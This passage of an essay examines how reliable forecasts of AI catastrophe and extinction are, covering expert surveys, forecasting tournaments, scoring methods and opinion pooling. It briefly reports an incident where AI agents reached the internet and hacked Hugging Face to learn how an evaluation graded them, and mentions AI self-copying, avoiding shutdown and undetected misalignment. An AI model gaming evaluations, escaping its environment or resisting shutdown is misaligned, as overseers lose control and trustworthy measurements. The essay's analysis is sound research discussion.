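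They could still be a minority of those who received the email. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed that AI is an existential threat. If many skeptics did the same, the median of 5% is too high. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group worked hard to avoid this bias, and notes that a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, with 53% more respondents, had a response rate of only 4%. The higher response rate is a good reason to prefer the AI Impacts survey, but it doesn't show what the 85% who didn't respond think.

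### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. They made forecasts, then discussed them in teams, wrote explanations and revised their numbers.

The median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For extinction by 2050, the medians were 0.03% and 1.1%, and for extinction by 2030, they were 0.0001% and 0.02%. The relative gap between the groups was smaller for later dates, falling from a factor of 200 for 2030 to about 37 for 2050 and about 8 for 2100.

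Individual estimates varied widely around these medians. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question about 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and some people answered exactly zero. The 29 AI experts were closer together, but apart from two outliers their answers still ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Reporting only the superforecasters' median of 0.38% therefore leaves out how much they disagreed.

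The superforecasters' low numbers also depended partly on doubts about AI progress. When the institute asked them to suppose that highly advanced AI would arrive by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. (The first figure is lower than 0.38% because it comes from a separate set of questions.)

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Tournaments normally reward forecasters for accuracy once the outcome is known. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the reward. Forecasters who predict that humanity will survive until 2100 would have to wait decades for theirs.

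The institute instead used reciprocal scoring, in which participants made their own forecasts and also predicted what other participants would forecast. The organizers could check those predictions as soon as the tournament ended. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes bonuses for people who both predicted the others' forecasts accurately and wrote persuasive explanations.

This method assumes that careful people who examine the same evidence should reach similar answers. Suppose a forecaster has to predict another team's median and loses points equal to the square of her error in percentage points. If that median is 0.4%, she loses 2.56 points for predicting 2% but only 0.01 for predicting 0.5%. She can't ask the other team for its forecast, so if she trusts its members to weigh the evidence well, her best strategy is to do the same.

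Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what others will say, which rewards accuracy only if the others are accurate. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% but expects the others to say 0.4% earns more by predicting 0.4%. She can still record 20% as her own forecast, but she isn't rewarded if it is right. If every team expects the others to say 1%, they can all earn bonuses by predicting 1%, however dangerous AI really is.

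The top fifth of superforecasters at predicting other people's forecasts had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. This could mean that the better forecasters were more skeptical, or that they understood their peers better. The organizers were still testing whether skill at predicting other people's forecasts is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting.

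### Two groups try to find out why they disagree

Some participants complained that many of their teammates had hardly taken part in the tournament, and readers suspected that the disagreement would shrink if people engaged with the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the institute's test of this idea in April and May 2023. The test was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

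Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that policy makers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

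The participants could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Their expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to look for cruxes, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. For a skeptic who starts at 1%, a good crux might be a discovery that she considers 20% likely and that would raise her estimate to 3.37% if it happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. One of the best cruxes for reducing disagreement between the groups was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by an expected 1.2 points or so.

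The groups disagreed much more about later events. Both thought AI would very likely outperform humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger.

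These disputes arose from different starting points. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. Each group had in effect chosen its own class of similar cases, which is the difficulty Knight described for unique events. The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted to see AI systems do something dangerous first.

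Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This may be sensible, because trusted peers who change their minds have probably learned something. But it also means that the 11 estimates in each group are not independent evidence.

The researchers chose participants who disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, helped find the concerned participants. The study is therefore better evidence about why people at the two ends disagree than about how much experts usually disagree. Some skeptics also objected to the idea that their estimates were reassuring. One thought policy should be the same for a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance.

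### How wording changes the answers

Wording had its largest effect in a sample of the public that the tournament's organizers questioned. When people gave the probability of human extinction from all causes by 2100 as a percentage, their median was 5%. When people answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of very unlikely events, the median was roughly a millionth of that. Accounts differ on whether it was 1 in 15 million or 1 in 30 million.

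Written as a percentage, 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067%, a number many people would probably never consider unless the question suggested it. The organizers changed both the format and the examples, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Experts are more used to small probabilities and might be less easily swayed. Still, the tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and these may have pulled participants' own estimates toward them.

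A subtler problem affected the first results from LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. It then reported the experts' average answer of 23% for rapid progress as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the expected share of panelists choosing an option is different from the option's probability. Someone certain that the panel will split evenly between slow and moderate would answer 50% for each, and those figures would not express any uncertainty. The institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

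The ninth wave's medians for each scenario don't depend on that question. But a regulator who wanted to combine the 2% and the 10% into one estimate would need the probability of rapid progress, which the 23% doesn't measure. The institute avoided this problem in a later question about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms most professionals at almost all non-physical work. It asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that such AI exists before 2100. The median expert answered 80%.

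Leaving out a date can also raise an estimate, because a forecast without a deadline covers every later century. AI Impacts therefore gave some of its 2023 respondents a version of the extinction question limited to the next 100 years.

### Separating definitions from beliefs

The table lists the main medians, newest first. The skeptics and the concerned participants are the two groups in the adversarial collaboration.

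| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% (2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid) |
| LEAP panel, May–June 2026 | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage within five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
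| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| Skeptics and concerned, April–May 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% and 20% |
| Same groups | More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 1% and 32% |
| Same groups | Extinction, loss of half the population or very low well-being because of AI, within 1,000 years | 30% and 40% |
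| Tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% |

The same people gave different probabilities because the questions defined the outcome differently. The tournament's superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was more than five times as likely as extinction. The skeptics' median rose 250-fold, from 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100 to 30% for the wider set of bad outcomes over 1,000 years, while the concerned group's median only doubled. The two groups nearly agreed on the broadest question, so much of their dispute is about how soon things will go badly and whether anyone will survive.

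Where two groups answered the same question, the gap between their estimates reflects different beliefs rather than different definitions. The AI experts' median for extinction was eight times the superforecasters', and the concerned group's median for existential catastrophe was more than 150 times the skeptics'. Whom the organizers invited may explain part of these gaps. Effective altruists have long worried about AI, and 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended one of their meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

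Two groups can also give the same number without agreeing. The LEAP experts and the AI researchers both had a median of 5%, but the LEAP panel was forecasting the death of a tenth of humanity, while the researchers were forecasting human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. If the institute had asked its panel about extinction, the median would presumably have been lower. But the researchers' question also covered permanent disempowerment, in which AI systems could take control of the world without killing anyone.

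## Whether the estimates are reliable enough to use

Gardiner's uncertainty condition can hold even when people have published probabilities, as long as those probabilities are "extremely insecure". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of human extinction from AI are too weak to support government policy. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and they think companies and other private decision makers may find them helpful. But they argue that a government must justify its restrictions to the people it restricts, because in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government forbids companies to release AI models that anyone can download, for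 example, it owes the companies and their users a reason, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% counts as a reason only if the forecaster can explain where the number came from.

### Three ways to support a probability

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by induction, by deduction or by appealing to judgment.

Induction starts from a reference class, a set of similar past events. Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. A different set of records might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction from AI, the reference classes forecasters have tried include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which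 are the main uncertainties. They agree with Knight that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented but would still have resembled failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but think that AI extinction is much less like anything on record.

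Deduction starts from a model that both sides trust. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how impacts become rarer as their energy increases, so they can work out the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust it would take to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computation human-level AI will need, which assumes that it needs about as much as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids. Even if it is right, it helps predict only when such AI will arrive, not whether people will control it.

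The remaining source of estimates is subjective judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think a subjective estimate still needs an inductive or deductive basis, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining that basis. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. In their written explanations, participants speculated about what a powerful AI system might do and used hardly any quantitative models. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views.

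Some forecasters try to make their judgment more systematic by dividing the path to extinction into steps and multiplying the probabilities. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes how the same method failed in 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. The stages were probably not independent, since a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones was more likely to survive the later ones. Multiplication also magnifies disagreement. If one forecaster gives each of six steps a probability of 80% and another gives each step 40%, their final estimates are 26% and 0.4%, a 64-fold difference.

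### Whether a track record can replace an explanation

People often trust forecasters who can't fully explain their numbers because those forecasters have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record justifies the same trust in forecasts of extinction. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, that record wouldn't convince anyone.

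They also argue that ordinary scoring can't detect forecasters who greatly overestimate rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she reports 1% for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. She is the worse forecaster, but it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that she would score worse under the logarithmic rule, a common scoring method. The two differ only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%, and even there the penalty for saying 1% is tiny.

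The calculation is right about overall scores, but an easier test would catch her. If she correctly gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events, about three should happen, and the chance that none does is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A few hundred questions about rare events would expose someone who habitually says 1% when the truth is one in a million. Telling 1 in 10,000 apart from one in a million would take tens of thousands of questions. The argument about the aliens is harder to answer, because a forecaster who is accurate about rare earthquakes and rare election results could still be wrong about AI.

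Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens also receives an infinite penalty, so a cautious forecaster torn between 0.01% and 1% has a reason to choose the higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are reasons for underestimation too, but find them less persuasive and leave them out. The omission matters because the errors measured so far are mostly underestimates of AI progress.

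### The case for forecasting anyway

A technical product manager at Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. She has also worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, and she disclosed both jobs, which give her a professional interest in the matter. She argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make claims about likelihood, but in words such as "negligible" that readers understand differently. A number, she says, lets others see how far apart two people are and what would change their minds.

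Her main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus opened a question about it on December 11, 2021. The community's forecast was 34% four days later, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. Meanwhile, newspapers and magazines published articles confidently predicting that Russia would not invade. The Metaculus forecasts didn't come from a theory of invasions, but a government would have been foolish to ignore them.

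The example shows that forecasts of unusual events can be useful, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny. They accept forecasting in geopolitics, where the same people answer hundreds of questions and soon find out whether they were right. People forecasting the invasion could also see Russian troops gathering at the border. Someone forecasting extinction by 2100 has no equally direct evidence and won't learn how accurate the forecast was.

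The product manager makes a better argument when she says that the exact probability of extinction matters less to policymakers than the warning signs forecasters identify along the way. She also suggests that people repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they call the danger hype, and that forecasters who keep predicting progress correctly probably understand its causes.

### What the first scores show

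The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether people who make accurate short-range forecasts also hold similar views on extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament had answers, and that September its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants on them. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so these results give no reason to prefer the more accurate forecasters' views on extinction.

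This is only weak evidence that forecasting skill is irrelevant. The 38 questions covered topics such as bioweapons, the price of green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so a high score needn't reflect an understanding of AI. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change did better than the typical individual forecaster, so the scores partly reward people for expecting little to happen. For now, though, nobody can use the tournament's scores to choose between an estimate of 0.38% and one of 3%.

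The results on AI alone were more striking. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
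| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't biased against technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The same error continued into 2026. Todd, though more bullish than most forecasters, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes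 equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. AI company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than most, although what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

### From errors about progress to errors about extinction

An estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 combines a judgment about how capable AI will become with a judgment about what will happen if it becomes that capable. Todd and the institute measured errors in forecasts of capabilities, and those errors show that many people should expect powerful AI sooner than they did. How much this should change an estimate of extinction depends on why the estimate was low.

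Assuming faster AI progress should change the estimate of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration very little. They already gave a 90% probability to AI outperforming humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. If they became certain of this, and thought an existential catastrophe possible only in that case, their estimate of its probability would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. The estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and the LEAP experts depend more on the pace of progress, and were four to five times higher when the forecasters assumed it would be faster. Corrections of this size matter for policy, but they can't account for the gap between the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, which mostly reflects different beliefs about control and survival.

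No short-range question has tested those beliefs. A forecaster's accuracy on mathematics benchmarks doesn't settle whether they are right about how difficult it would be to kill everyone. The economic forecasts also give some support to the view that capable AI will change the world slowly.

Even if forecasters were well calibrated, their forecasts of AI catastrophe would be hard to use because they include guesses about what governments and companies will do. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that the probability of an asteroid strike has a clear baseline, which is what will happen if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because people build it, and companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of catastrophe is 20% if governments allow a technology and 1% if they restrict it, and she is 70%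 sure that they will restrict it. Her overall forecast is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1%, or 6.7%. A government deciding whether to restrict the technology needs the 20% and the 1%. If it reads the 6.7% as the risk of doing nothing, it will be falsely reassured, because that figure already includes the 70% chance of restriction.

### Smaller harms

Estimates become less reliable the further an event is from anything on record. titotal illustrates this with a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which researchers found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and how often attacks that deadly occur. Within the range of the data, this relationship gives a useful probability that an attack will kill at least 100 people. titotal extended it to the whole human race and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years, a figure he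 tells readers not to take very seriously. The death tolls in the data span about three powers of ten, and extinction is about seven powers of ten beyond them.

Small errors grow large over that distance. Suppose one analyst thinks that attacks ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, and another thinks they are thirty times as rare. Their estimates differ by a factor of three for an attack ten times deadlier than any in the data, and by a factor of 3^7, or 2,187, for one ten million times deadlier.

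The smaller AI harms in the surveys resemble events that have already happened. Cyberattacks and infrastructure failures have long records, and AI systems already cause incidents that researchers can count. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The LEAP medians for a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050 ranged from 35% to 70%.

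That range is wide, but it may not affect the decision. Suppose the event would do $100 billion in damage, and a $10 billion security program would halve its probability. The program would reduce the expected loss by $17.5 billion at a probability of 35% and by $35 billion at 70%, so it is worth its cost either way. A regulator could decide this by ordinary expected value, and the uncertainty condition would not be met.

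An AI catastrophe as LEAP defines it would kill roughly ten times as many people as the Second World War, which makes it much closer to extinction than to a cyberattack. The history of disease and conflict would provide some guidance if the catastrophe happened through a pandemic or a nuclear war, but almost none if AI systems took control and killed people for reasons of their own. A forecaster's single figure combines these routes, so part of it may be fairly well supported while the rest is close to a guess.

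Forecasts of narrowly defined events are easier to make reliable, but they may be less informative about what people care about. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI milestones because forecasters can build a track record on them. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that AI would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. But the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought a system could pass those exams without being able to replace workers, let alone threaten anyone.

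### Risks that experts call "low"

Some of the people with the best access to evidence about AI systems give their conclusions in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers, among other dangers, whether the company's own models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It concludes that the models are "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned in a way that would show in most situations but that the company has failed to notice. It supports this with four arguments, whose respective conclusions are that such misalignment is "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely". The company thinks it is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

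Independent lines of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion than any of them does alone, so the step from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" may be sound. It is hard to check without numbers, because the result depends on how strong each argument is and how much their assumptions overlap. The words are also vague unless their author ties them to ranges. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance that the company contains it would put the chance of uncontained misalignment at 2%. Another who takes them to mean 0.5% and 70% would put it at 0.15%. With the imaginary payoffs used earlier, where the break-even probability was 1.96%, the first reader would narrowly favor restricting the system and the second would clearly favor proceeding. *Reading It For The Cybers*, a blogger's commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026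 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company's overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in its previous report to "low". That could mean the estimated danger doubled or rose twentyfold.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods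 would detect a higher risk. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's reason is better than most of the reasons behind estimates for 2100. A system that lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe won't cause one, whatever its aims, and researchers can test skills. This is a modest version of the deductive support that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. But METR's reason weakens as models become more capable, and it depends on the tests finding what a system can do. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and thinks it is hard to put a confident limit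 on the risk even over a period of months.

Anthropic's "low" rating applied to the models it had in July, so it is also compatible with a much higher estimate for future systems. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, put the chance of extinction above 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that this estimate covered the next decade, so Hubinger was forecasting systems that nobody has built. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public will mistake Hubinger's 10% for an expert measurement, although no established field has a record of predicting extinction from AI. Hubinger's expertise covers how current systems behave and how researchers try to align them, which gives him a better basis for judging the July models than for judging the next ten years.

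### Opposite conclusions from the same doubt

Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are unreliable. They conclude that governments should reject policies such as restricting AI development. Under Gardiner's principle, however, this unreliability is one of the conditions for taking precautions. Unreliable estimates are therefore not enough on their own to justify either rejecting such policies or taking precautions.

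Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, so they treat doubt about the estimates as a reason not to restrict. They say so in a footnote explaining why they examine reasons for overestimating the risk and set aside reasons for underestimating it. They recommend policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. In effect, they test each precaution at the lowest probability in the range, whereas a cautious government using maxmin expected utility tests it at the highest. Another reader, commenting under their essay, asks why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. In the earlier example with a range from 0.12% to 20%, neither option passes both tests, since proceeding is better at the low end and restricting is better at the high end.

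Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof rests on the idea that governments must justify themselves to the public. Rawls used a similar idea to support the opposite conclusion, that shaky probabilities are a reason to guard against the worst outcome. The dispute is over which decision needs justifying, and for Narayanan and Kapoor it is the decision to restrict people's freedom. A defender of Gardiner's principle can answer that a government must also justify itself to the people it lets developers endanger, and that they won't accept the excuse that nobody could measure the danger. Preventing harm to others is an ordinary reason for limiting freedom. But Narayanan and Kapoor think reasonable people can reject the controversial belief that the danger exists, so this answer works only if the threat is credible.

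Narayanan and Kapoor also make the factual claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. The Metaculus product manager asks by how much. They don't need a number to answer her, since people can know that one policy is safer than another without knowing how safe either is. But they do need evidence about what makes AI dangerous, and they think there is very little. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, one that people can keep under control as it gradually spreads. The argument is reasonable, but it starts from one side of the dispute over whether AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" doesn't mean predictable, which makes it harder for them to rule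 out the other side.

Besides its conditions about uncertainty, credible threats and forgone gains, Gardiner's principle requires a precaution that avoids the worst outcome. This requirement fails if a restriction would only move development to less careful companies or countries, because extinction would then be possible with or without the restriction, and maximin would give no reason to prefer either option. Someone can therefore accept that the probability of extinction is too unreliable to use and still oppose restrictions, because they think the benefits of AI are too valuable to lose or that the restrictions would not remove the danger.

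## Whether disagreement is enough by itself

Narayanan and Kapoor judge estimates of AI risk by the reasoning behind them. A different argument relies only on the fact that the estimates disagree:

1. Informed people who share the same evidence give probabilities of AI catastrophe that differ by a factor of 100 or more.
2. Discussion does not close the gap.
3. If informed people still disagree this much after discussing the same evidence, the evidence does not warrant any particular number.
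4. If the evidence warrants no particular number, the uncertainty condition holds.
5. So the uncertainty condition holds for AI catastrophe.

The best evidence for the first two premises is the adversarial collaboration between AI skeptics and people concerned about AI. After eight weeks of discussion, the skeptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%.

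Disagreement about the probabilities would be enough for a principle that required only deep uncertainty, which by definition includes cases where the parties cannot agree on them. Knightian uncertainty does not include disagreement, since people can argue about a probability that the evidence settles and agree about one that it leaves open. Gardiner's condition depends on how insecure the estimates are, so anyone who applies it to AI because of disagreement must show that the disagreement makes the estimates insecure.

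Persistent disagreement doesn't prove that evidence is lacking. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said when asked whether adversarial collaborations had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those who reported no change cited strong evidence for their original view, so people can keep disagreeing because they think their evidence is good.

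### What disagreement reveals about the evidence

Premise 3 is the most doubtful step. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025) describes two views that bear on it. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude toward a claim. If that is right, at least one of the two groups has misjudged the evidence, but the other may have judged it correctly. According to permissivism, the same evidence can justify different probabilities, so both groups may be reasonable. Neither view implies that no probability is warranted.

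The argument could also rest on a weaker premise, that a regulator with no reason to trust one group more than the other can't simply adopt either group's number. Whether she then lacks a usable probability depends on what she should do instead.

Philosophers have mostly studied this question for epistemic peers, who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. In a well-known example by David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates that each person owes $43 while the other calculates $45. Christensen thinks each should become less confident and treat the two answers as equally likely to be right. Others think a person may sometimes keep her original answer. The friends can redo the calculation on paper, but the two groups in the AI study have no comparable way to check their answers.

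The three main proposals for peers who can't settle the matter are to combine their probabilities into one, keep the whole set, or each hold on to their own view.

### Why Aumann's theorem does not settle it

A famous theorem by Robert Aumann seems to rule out the problem of disagreement. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) summarizes it, rational Bayesians must have identical current probabilities if they have identical priors (their probabilities before receiving any evidence) and if their current probabilities and rationality are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge among them when each knows it, each knows that the others know it, and so on.

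The skeptics and the concerned group learned each other's estimates and still disagreed, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions must be false in their case. The assumption of identical priors is the most likely to be false, since the two groups reasoned from different historical patterns.

People with different priors can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and a Bayesian who receives new evidence multiplies her odds by a factor that reflects the strength of that evidence. The concerned group's odds are 0.25, which is 208 times the skeptics' odds of about 0.0012. If both groups agree about the strength of a finding, they multiply their odds by the same factor, and the ratio remains 208. Enough evidence pointing the same way would bring both probabilities close to 0 or both close to 1, but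 nobody has that much evidence about AI catastrophe.

The theorem also doesn't identify which group should revise its probabilities. It implies that the two groups can't both be ideal reasoners with the same priors, which a regulator could have guessed without it.

### Moving to a pooled number

Combining several people's probabilities into one is called pooling. If the regulator can pool the two estimates, she has a probability after all, and the argument from disagreement seems to fail. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) focuses on three methods: averaging the probabilities, taking their geometric average, and multiplying them.

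The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is 10.06%. For an event that either happens or doesn't, geometric pooling means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. The odds of 0.0012 and 0.25 give pooled odds of about 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%.

There is a good argument for each method. Suppose the regulator thinks that one of the two groups has the right probability, and that each is equally likely to be right. Her probability should then be ½ × 0.12% + ½ × 20%, which is the ordinary average.

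The argument for geometric pooling is that it gives the same result whether the regulator pools before or after taking account of new evidence. Suppose both groups learn of a finding that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The skeptics' estimate rises to 1.2% and the concerned group's to 71%. The regulator gets 36% if she averages these new estimates, but 53% if she averages the original estimates and then takes account of the finding. It seems wrong that the order should matter. With geometric pooling she gets 15% either way.

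In the earlier example with imaginary payoffs, the break-even probability was 1.96%, which lies between the two pooled figures. A government that uses the ordinary average expects to lose about 41 by letting developers proceed, so it restricts the AI system. A government that uses geometric pooling expects to gain about 1.3 by letting them proceed, so it allows them to. The weights also matter, because if the second government gave the concerned group 53% of the weight instead of half, its pooled probability would rise to about 2% and it would restrict the system.

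Pooling therefore gives the regulator a probability but not a secure one, because an equally defensible method would have reversed her decision. The Bayesian can say that she has to choose some method and that her choice produces a probability, but Gardiner's condition depends on whether she knows enough about the likelihoods to rely on that probability. Elkin and Pettigrew think that no single method of pooling suits every occasion, so she can't appeal to a generally correct one.

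### Keeping the whole set

In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler propose that peers who disagree should adopt the set of all their probabilities. A member of either group who learned of the disagreement would then replace her single estimate with a lower probability of catastrophe of 0.12% and an upper probability of 20%.

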